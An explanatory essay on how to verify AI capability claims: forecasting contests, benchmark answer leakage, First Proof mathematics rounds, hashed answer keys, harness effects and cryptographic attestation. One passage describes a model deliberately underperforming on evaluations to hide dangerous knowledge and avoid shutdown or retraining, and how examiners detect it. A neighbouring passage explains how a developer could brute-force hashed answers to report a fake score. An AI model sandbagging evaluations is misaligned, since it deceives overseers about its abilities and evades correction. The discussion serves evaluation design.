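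The AI systems' first two places add less evidence of ability than the headlines implied. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, noted in Telling the Future that AI systems held five of the top ten places while the summer Cup was still running. If those ten forecasters were equally good and only luck decided their order, AI systems would take the top two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). Their five places in the top ten are therefore better evidence of ability than their order within it.

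The rise from eighth place to first also exaggerates progress if more bots entered each season, because the best of a large group tends to be luckier than the best of a small one. Metaculus's separate bot tournament grew from 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 to 274 in summer 2026. If the number of bots in the Cup grew at a similar rate, the top bot would have climbed somewhat even if the bots had not improved.

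Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, either. De Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI systems equal skilled people. He has a commercial reason to say the opposite, which makes his caution somewhat more credible.

Another difference between the Cup and the tournament with hidden Pros is that Cup entrants can copy the crowd's forecast. On its main site, Metaculus shows participants this combined forecast after a question has been open for a while. It has ranked in the top ten of the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. An entrant can start from the crowd's number and change it only when they have a reason to. Both people and bots can do this, so it doesn't make the Cup unfair, but a high place doesn't show how well an entrant would forecast without the crowd.

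### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has by far the most questions, but it compares AI systems with people least directly. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while today's AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. The two groups have no questions in common, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

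The Forecasting Research Institute therefore relies on its adjustment for difficulty. On market questions, this compares each side's score with the market price's score. Suppose the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the price scored 0.12, and an AI system scores 0.07 on later questions where the price scores 0.09. Both beat the price by 0.02, so the benchmark ranks them equal.

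The adjustment is fair only if beating the price by 0.02 is as difficult in 2026 as it was in 2024. If traders have become better at pricing events, the AI system has done something harder than the superforecasters did, and the adjustment doesn't show this. Its task was easier if the later questions happen to be ones that traders price badly. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable as time passes.

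In January 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI entries by 0.017 in Brier score, about a year of progress at the models' usual rate. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that an AI system would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably already done so. It gave one-sided p-values for the hypothesis that a system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters.

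| Developer | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, so the data don't show a difference between the systems and the superforecasters, but they don't show equality either. A one-sided p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to specify in advance what margin counts as negligible and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. It carefully describes the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance".

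The evidence for AI is stronger on questions that the benchmark generates from statistical series. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. On market questions, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant in the spring by 80.3 to 75.8 on the benchmark's index. Cassi's system later became the first to rank above the superforecaster median on those questions.

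Cassi's market forecasts depend partly on market prices. When its forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by almost 0.01. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so Cassi's use of them doesn't invalidate the comparison.

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. Its first objection is that the human score dates from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Telling the Future says that top human forecasters now use AI for their research, so today's superforecasters would probably do better than their predecessors, though nobody has measured how much better.

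The second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment has its superforecasters discuss each question and revise. Good Judgment cites randomised experiments in which teams forecast better than individuals. The benchmark uses the median of many superforecasters, which should provide part of a team's advantage, but not the part that comes from discussion. The superforecasters also had nine days for their questions, while AI teams get 24 hours.

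A reader who commented on an earlier post by Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. This is a fair criticism of the comparison for the benchmark's own models, but it applies less to the best outside entries, because xAI's system averaged eight forecasts and Cassi's combined several models.

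Good Judgment's third objection is that a forecaster can rely largely on a database to answer some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute replies, in effect, that market questions often require judgement about unprecedented events. Breaking down the market scores by question type would do more to settle this than further examples from either side.

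Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds an objection from superforecasters surveyed by the institute. Developers test many systems every two weeks, and one respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This is a serious objection to a claim based on the top entry alone. It is less convincing when 17 entries rank above the superforecasters at once, although these aren't 17 independent successes, because the entries share many questions and several come from the same team.

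In the same survey, which the institute published in February 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Many respondents doubted that beating that score would mean much.

Each side has something to gain. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI tools. It says AI has not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, but concedes the sample is small. The institute benefits from the public interest that a headline about parity brings to its benchmark, but it listed the main weaknesses of its comparison in the same announcement.

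In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment proposes a direct contest in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, with enough questions for a meaningful result. He says no AI laboratory has accepted his invitation. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap. Good Judgment fears that people would again work alone, so the new round would be out of date as soon as the AI systems improved.

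Metaculus's contest with its Pros already meets most of Hatch's conditions, and it lets the human team members talk to each other. Hatch replies that Pros are not superforecasters, a title Good Judgment considers granting only to people who have answered at least 100 questions on its public site. But Metaculus also chooses its Pros for their forecasting records, and Good Judgment cited their "large margin" over AI as evidence in July. The Pros had that margin in 2024 and 2025, but it was close to zero in both seasons of 2026.

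### Whether AI can pull ahead

AI could match the best human forecasters without contradicting the sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The two computer scientists, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people have already removed most of the rest.

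We can't tell from the Pros' Brier score alone how much AI could improve on them, because even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the Pros beat someone who says 50% to everything by about 0.13, so their Brier score is about 0.12. If every question had a true chance of 86% or 14%, a perfect forecaster would also score about 0.12, and AI could not improve on the Pros. If the true chances were 95% or 5%, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.05, and AI could improve on the Pros by about 0.07.

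Kapoor and Narayanan claim that trained forecasters are close to the limit of accuracy, and past comparisons between people don't settle whether they are right. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. This shows that ordinary forecasters were a long way from the limit, but disproving the claim about trained forecasters would require a forecaster that outperforms them.

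To refute them, an AI system would have to beat a team of trained people on geopolitical questions by a margin both sides had agreed was meaningful, then do it again on new questions. Profits from share trading wouldn't count, nor would winning a Cup against individuals. The examiner would also have to limit the people's tools, because a team that could consult the competing AI system could adopt its forecasts and never fall far behind. Such limits are already hard to define in practice. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI like another professional helping him.

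No published result comes close to refuting this claim. The Pros have been ahead in all six seasons, though only nominally in the last two. The questions covered business, sport, science and geopolitics. The spring interval makes a true bot lead of more than about 2.4 points unlikely, but the summer interval would allow a lead of 6 points.

The trend is a clearer test. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that standard AI models, without specialised harnesses, would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten estimates that these models are improving by 0.9 points a month, or almost 11 points a year. If the top bots keep improving at that rate, they should be about 10 points ahead of the Pros by summer 2027, a lead large enough to detect in one season of 100 questions. If the bots instead stay within a few points of the Pros for several seasons while the underlying models get better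 at other tasks, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right.

Between spring and summer 2026, the bots gained one point on the Pros, compared with the three or four expected from the trend. The standard error of that change is about 3.7 points, so the result is consistent with both continued progress and no progress. Astral Codex Ten generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but has found no decisive argument against their prediction, and expects a good indication of whether it is right within a year and a decisive answer within two.

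### Questions the contests leave out

All three contests mostly use questions about single events that resolve within months, but decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they took a given action. AI systems have done badly on such conditional questions, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still worse at them than top superforecasters. The experts expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They are preparing a new benchmark.

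Conditional questions also have to be asked in large numbers, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the question is how a Democratic victory would affect share prices and the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. When each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, an examiner needs about 500 questions to get 100 that can be scored.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a voter or a minister what effect a choice would have. Suppose that the winner of an election makes no difference to the economy, but a bad economy raises the Democrats' chance of winning from 30% to 70%, and the chance of a bad economy the following year from 20% to 60%. If the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election, it will be bad the following year 48% of the time after a Democratic victory and 32% of the time after a Republican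 one. Both forecasts are correct, but someone who used them to decide how to vote would blame the Democrats for a downturn that began before they won.

An AI forecaster could reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for each combination of background conditions and comparing only cases that are otherwise alike. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

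Such a study is difficult because history happens only once, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play the rest many times to observe the effect that the AI had to predict. The game is much simpler than the world, so the AI's accuracy in it won't carry over directly. But they can still measure how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones, and that loss may be similar outside the game.

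Both human and AI forecasters have had trouble predicting progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of underestimates. Events given a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty, and questions about AI are closely linked, so the series may amount to one large mistake. The usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before, may also fail in a field changing so fast. According to the institute's experts, telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out the consequences.

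Long-range forecasts have hardly any track record. The Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment noted in early 2026 that ForecastBench's longer-range questions had not yet resolved. Riviere believes people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one useful study of forecasts over 25 years, and all of its forecasters were human.

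Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked whether people would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The three answers are close, but that could be because all three forecasters drew the same wrong conclusion from the discouraging history of cold vaccines.

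## Examinations with unseen questions

An examiner who already has the answers can mark an exam at once, whereas a forecast can't be scored until the events happen. But those answers may reach the claimant before the test. Problems can also arise in running the model, deciding how many attempts it gets, or marking its work. Each of these steps has caused trouble in mathematics and programming exams, the ones AI companies cite most often.

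### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had already reported and fixed in a public software project. The model gets the bug report and the unfixed code, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. Companies routinely quoted their scores when they released a model, until OpenAI stopped in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

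One problem is leakage, because the repairs are public and language models train on public code. To test for it, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description. Google's model, given only a task's identification number, recited a new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them while questioning, so another model checked for that and staff reviewed the worst cases. The audit shows that answers leaked, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models remembered, so it doesn't show how much the leaks raised scores.

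The other reason is bad marking. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

There are 82 of those faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the set. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a perfect score would be evidence of leaked answers. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The limit is approximate because OpenAI describes some of these tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the software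 version that introduced that setting.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and less serious leaks. It has since audited that set for faults as well. Leading models had improved from passing 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

### Keeping the answers from the claimant

Private questions are safer, as long as the claimant doesn't have them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems belonging to Epoch AI, a research organisation. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI has them all. OpenAI therefore has some of the answers to a test on which it reports its own scores. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on those answers, but outsiders have to take its word that it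 didn't.

Epoch AI can check for a leak by comparing a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has and the problems Epoch held back. Suppose a model solves 60% of 250 shared problems and 45% of 50 held-back ones. The 15-point gap has a standard error of 7.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from luck, and a leak that raised the score by five points would go unnoticed. The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, which is only safe if someone divided the problems at random.

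First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, took its questions from their own unfinished papers. In February 2026 they published ten statements that they had proved, each in about five pages or less, but had never put on the internet or mentioned in a talk. They posted the proofs in encrypted form to fix their answers in advance without letting anyone read them. They released the proofs on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

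Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues had to try their questions on AI models beforehand, to check that the models interpreted them correctly and didn't find an existing answer. This meant sending the questions to the companies that run the models. They turned off training on the conversations, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. For a second round in June, they used a service that retained nothing. They explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they therefore couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which wasn't available without data retention.

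A new question can still closely resemble published work. The mathematician Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on his published theorem about the shortest strip of paper that makes a Möbius band. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and one of them reused his terms and labels, sometimes line by line, without citing him. This showed that they could find and adapt a known argument, which is a useful ability but a lesser one than solving the problem from scratch. On a question about random processes, however, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

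The models that the organisers tried in the spring trial runs solved none of the ten questions used in the June examination, so the results don't show what share of all such questions AI can solve. The results can also exaggerate progress, because a model that solves a question in half of its attempts may fail it in the trial by chance and solve it in the examination without having improved.

### Marking with a hashed answer key

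An examiner may want developers to test their own models without revealing the answers, for example because the answers would help someone build a weapon. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing the questions with only a hash of each answer, the same kind of fingerprint that forecasters use to seal predictions.

1. Experts write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical.
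2. They combine each answer with its question, compute the hash and send the question and hash to an auditor.
3. The other experts answer the questions and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough of the hashes agree, without ever seeing an answer.
4. The auditor publishes those questions and hashes.
5. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

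Including the question in the hash prevents an attacker from using one prepared list of hashed answers for every question. The method can't mark a proof or an essay, because an answer has to match the experts' character for character. "Sulfuric acid" would count as wrong if the experts had written "sulphuric acid".

Short answers are easy to guess. If the answer is yes or no, anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. *Hashmarks* therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, trying both answers to a yes-or-no question still takes only two minutes, while trying every whole number below 1,000 takes 17 hours. Trying a list of 100,000 chemical names takes 69 days on one core, but less than two hours on a thousand cores.

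A language model makes guessing even faster, because it can list the most likely answers first. If the right one is among its top hundred, the developer finds it in under two hours. He can check each guess against the published hashes himself, so he can keep trying until every answer matches and then report a perfect score. He could also invent the score. Hashmarks are thus useful to a developer who wants to know what his model can do, but his report is weak evidence for anyone else. An examiner can fix this by collecting one set of answers from the model before publishing the hashes.

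### Who runs the model

In its February round, First Proof let anyone enter and didn't check how entrants obtained their proofs. OpenAI spent about a week on the problems with a model it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, and passed its work to ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

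Having an expert choose the best of several attempts can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a model finds a correct proof one time in four. If it makes five attempts and an expert can recognise a correct proof, the success rate is 76%. If someone picks one of the five at random, the rate is still 25%, so the expert's choice adds 51 percentage points. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, raised a similar objection in Scientific American, asking how anyone could then judge "how much is human and how much is AI".

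Several versions of the model also took the test. According to one of OpenAI's researchers, the model could solve two of the problems at first and at least three more as its training continued. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

The organisers responded by running the next two rounds themselves.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
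| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Attempts | No limit | One, within 24 hours | One, within 24 hours |
| Human help | Not checked | None allowed | None allowed |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with penalties for errors |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |

In June, First Proof ran each system on rented computers and collected the answers when the system finished or the 24 hours ran out. It then published the questions, answers, code, logs and costs. Entrants could use only models already available to the public, which excluded unreleased models like the one OpenAI had used in February. This rule makes the results easier to check, but they may not reflect the companies' best models.

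The October round tested five systems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models they used, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports their scores.

| System | Main models | Correct answers out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
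| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Ten questions are too few to reveal small differences in ability. If a system gets seven right, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Comparing rounds is even harder. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in June, but *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the system's makers, counts six correct answers in June, which would make the gain three. First Proof also changed the questions and scoring for October, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining the two rounds into a single success rate.

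### The software around the model

Three of the October systems used GPT-6 Astra, yet their scores ranged from four to nine. Much of the difference may come from the harness. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, someone could put all ten questions to GPT-6 Astra about fifty times, but would then have to pick out the correct proofs.

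The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

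The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to write down any information it needs to keep between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
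| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting moves the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly matters, and the 99.9% is the best of six similar results. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

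TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's memory features also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. If the features also tripled its score of 7.8%, it would reach about 23%, still far below 99.9%. The newer model is therefore much better on either harness, though by less than the headlines suggested.

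Which score to use depends on the claim. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what customers get from OpenAI's products. A company that says its model has reached a human level should state the harness along with the score. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

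A third harness let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs, and the model built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which can't be compared directly with the human results.

### Who marks the answers

A program can mark a whole number or a formula, as on FrontierMath, but so far people have to judge whether a research proof written in ordinary mathematical language is correct. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. The contest's coordinators, who mark the students' papers, marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

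An independent examiner is better, because a company that picks its own markers can pick lenient ones. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing its proofs, so that any mathematician could look for mistakes. Official marking can establish that a proof is correct, but not how many attempts the company made or whether a person helped.

Research proofs are harder to mark than Olympiad answers because few people know each field, and the marker may have no official solution of the same kind to compare them with. OpenAI first said six of its February proofs were probably correct, but withdrew the one for problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six proofs by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians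 struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one of the six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, publicly available models confidently offered proofs of all ten statements, but only two of the proofs held up.

For the June round, First Proof recruited 30 experts as referees and assigned two or three to each of the systems' answers. It gave the answers random animal names to hide which company or team had produced them. The referees found that the AI proofs often explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, so a marker who checked only the easy parts would pass such a proof. Some proofs also cited papers that didn't contain the results attributed to them.

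The definition of a pass also matters. In June, First Proof counted an answer as correct if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees weren't sure whether an error was minor, they asked whether another expert could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or cited its sources poorly. One answer to Schwartz's problem therefore passed, although the report says a journal would probably have rejected it at once for using his work without credit.

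Another problem was to find the values of a probability for which a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it could prove the inequality only for extremely small values. ProofCouncil did not find their method but settled some other cases, including a family that appeared to be new. The referees passed its answer, although neither ProofCouncil nor the mathematicians had solved the problem completely. A count of "problems solved" does not show such differences, so readers need the referees' reports as well as the total.

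First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests, and uses the money for expenses such as modest research funding for its referees. The companies can't attach conditions to these donations, and anyone who suspects favouritism can check the published answers and reports.

In October, First Proof also began to penalise wrong answers. Referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and a blank counted as zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so a system should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong. Without the penalty, it loses nothing by submitting a convincing but wrong proof, and a mathematician has to spend hours finding the error. Anthropic's system, Siege, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right.

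Once the solutions are public, anyone can take the test, but the result is weaker evidence. The makers of a harness called Ansatz ran it on the October questions, taking care to keep the solutions out of its input. They then had a second language model compare its results with the published ones. They state that this model did not review the proofs. A system can pass such a check by reaching the right conclusion through a faulty argument.

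### Showing which model answered

First Proof's organisers start the systems themselves, but the systems call models that run on the companies' own computers. The organisers can't see whether GPT-6 Astra produced an answer or OpenAI substituted a stronger model. They describe the systems' autonomy in June as "near-guaranteed".

A cryptographic proof can close this gap. The company first publishes a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how it responds. After the model answers a question, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the weights with that hash produced that answer to that question. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. *Hashmarks* suggests this as a future way for developers to prove their scores. The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than answering the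 question, and research problems already require hours of computing.

Secure hardware does much the same thing with less computation. The chip computes a hash of the program and weights loaded into it. It then signs a record of that hash, the question and the answer, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in and the company can't extract. The examiner verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches the one the company published. They have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

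Both methods need two further precautions. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a company could run the model a thousand times and certify only the best answer. To prevent this, the examiner can supply the random numbers, so each question has only one valid run. The certificate also has to cover everything the model received, including its instructions, or someone could add a hint to the question.

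Even with a valid certificate, the model may have learned the answers in training. The company can rule this out by publishing the hash of the weights before the examiner writes the questions. OpenAI couldn't have done this for its February entry because the model was still changing during the week of the test.

### What a low mark shows

A low mark may reflect the test or how it was run rather than the model's ability. In June, ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one mathematics problem because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. Momus is a system from Princeton, and its makers believe a similar fault corrupted at least four of its calls. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

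Such faults weaken the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass. In the first example, able models pass the original test 80% of the time and others 2.1%, so a pass multiplies the odds of ability by 38 and a failure divides them by 4.9. If a poor harness makes half of the able models that would have passed fail instead, only 40% of able models pass. A pass then still multiplies the odds by 19, but a failure divides them by only 1.6. Someone who thought a model had a 50% chance of having the ability would lower that to 17% after it failed the original test, but only to 38% after it failed with the poor harness.

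A developer or its model may also have a reason to aim for a low mark. If regulators restrict models that can explain how to make weapons, a developer gains by reporting that its model did badly. *Hashmarks* suggests that an advanced model could hide its knowledge of a subject such as cyberwarfare to avoid being shut down or retrained. The paper acknowledges that its protocol can't ensure honest answers from the model or the developer.

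An examiner can sometimes detect that a model is deliberately underperforming if it scores well below chance. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses gets about 50 right and has a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer. A model that scores 30 therefore probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But if a model deliberately scores 50, the examiner can't tell from the score whether it knows the answers or is guessing.

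A failure is more informative if the examiner has tried to raise the score by giving the model better prompts, more time and the harness its developer recommends. It helps if someone who wants the model to pass chooses these settings. If the model still fails, it is less likely to have the ability, though it may pass with another harness. Once a model has passed on unseen questions, with the answers kept secret and no human help, a later failure with a worse harness cannot show that it lacked the ability.

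## Feats whose result anyone can check

An exam needs someone to keep the answers secret and someone competent to mark the work. Some problems need neither, because they are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn finds the smaller factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt, but anyone can then confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication.

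As numbers grow, finding their prime factors becomes difficult much faster than checking the answer does. RSA, a widely used encryption method, commonly relies on numbers of 617 digits. A laptop can multiply two primes of half that length in far less than a second, but nobody has publicly shown a way to recover the primes from their product. If a claimant did so, neither luck nor lenient marking could explain the result.

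A claimant can cheat by multiplying two large primes and pretending to have factored the result, so the number has to come from the examiner. But an examiner who makes the number this way also knows the factors and could leak them. Drawing the digits in a public lottery is safer, because nobody knows the factors beforehand. Some random numbers are easy to factor because all their factors except the largest are small, so the examiner should draw ten numbers and ask for the factors of every one.

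Even then, the feat shows only that the claimant can factor large numbers. He might have a superhuman AI, but he might also have a quantum computer or a clever method he found himself.

### Proving a solution without revealing it

Someone who can break an encryption system by factoring a large number may not want to publish the factors. A zero-knowledge proof lets them convince an examiner that they know a solution without revealing anything else about it. For example, they could prove that they know how to colour a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, which can be very hard to do, without showing the colouring.

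1. He shuffles his colours at random, so that all the red countries might become green, and seals each country's colour with its own hash commitment.
2. The examiner picks one border at random.
3. He opens the commitments for the two countries on that border, and she checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new shuffle in each round.

If he has no valid colouring, at least one border is wrong in every round. On a map with 100 borders, he passes a single round at most 99% of the time, and passes 1,000 rounds in a row at most about once in 23,000 tries. The examiner learns nothing about his colouring, because each round shows her only two different colours in random order. Cryptographers can translate the claim "I have a proof of this theorem" into an enormous puzzle of this kind.

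*AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) adapts the idea for a lone inventor who has built a human-level AI and fears that governments or companies will steal it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The paper's "SuperCAPTCHA" is a task that only a person or a human-level AI could do, repeated so many times that all the people in the world couldn't finish it in the time allowed. One example is describing 100 billion random images in two minutes. Each of 7 billion people would have to describe about 14 images, or one every eight seconds.

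Nobody could check 100 billion descriptions, so human graders check a random sample. This part of the proposal works well. If 300 randomly chosen descriptions are all good, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set are bad, however large the set is.

The test could also be much smaller, because it only has to be too much work for the people the claimant could have hired, not for all of humanity. If the claimant could have hired 10,000 people who each describe one image a minute, they could describe 100,000 images in ten minutes, so a test of a million images in that time would be ten times more than they could manage.

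Despite its title, the paper doesn't describe a zero-knowledge proof in the sense above. The inventor hands over his system's answers, which a rival could study or train a model on, whereas the map-colouring examiner provably learns nothing. Yampolskiy simply assumes that the inventor can protect the system itself.

The argument also depends on the task being "AI-complete", meaning that every problem people can solve can be converted into it. Yampolskiy cites a 1992 encyclopedia that put image understanding in this category. Commercial models now describe photographs in detail, but people still argue about whether any of them has human-level intelligence. A claimant could pass the image test by renting enough copies of an ordinary model. Yampolskiy adds that the inventor could let the AI design its own SuperCAPTCHAs, but this would bring back the loophole of letting a claimant make his own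 number.

### Proof by speed

In William Gibson's novel *Agency*, the characters take instructions over the phone from something that claims to be a superhuman AI but could just as well be a group of people. An AI with only a chat window could address this doubt by answering many complicated questions, all sent at once, within seconds. This is harder over the phone, because the questions arrive one at a time and someone who is good with a search engine might keep up.

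The questions have to be unpredictable, or people could prepare the answers, and they have to require thought. Suppose the examiner asks for the next number in a series where each number is 17 less than the square of the one before. A person would need a while to work this out in their head, but a short program can compute it instantly, so a fast answer shows only that a computer is involved.

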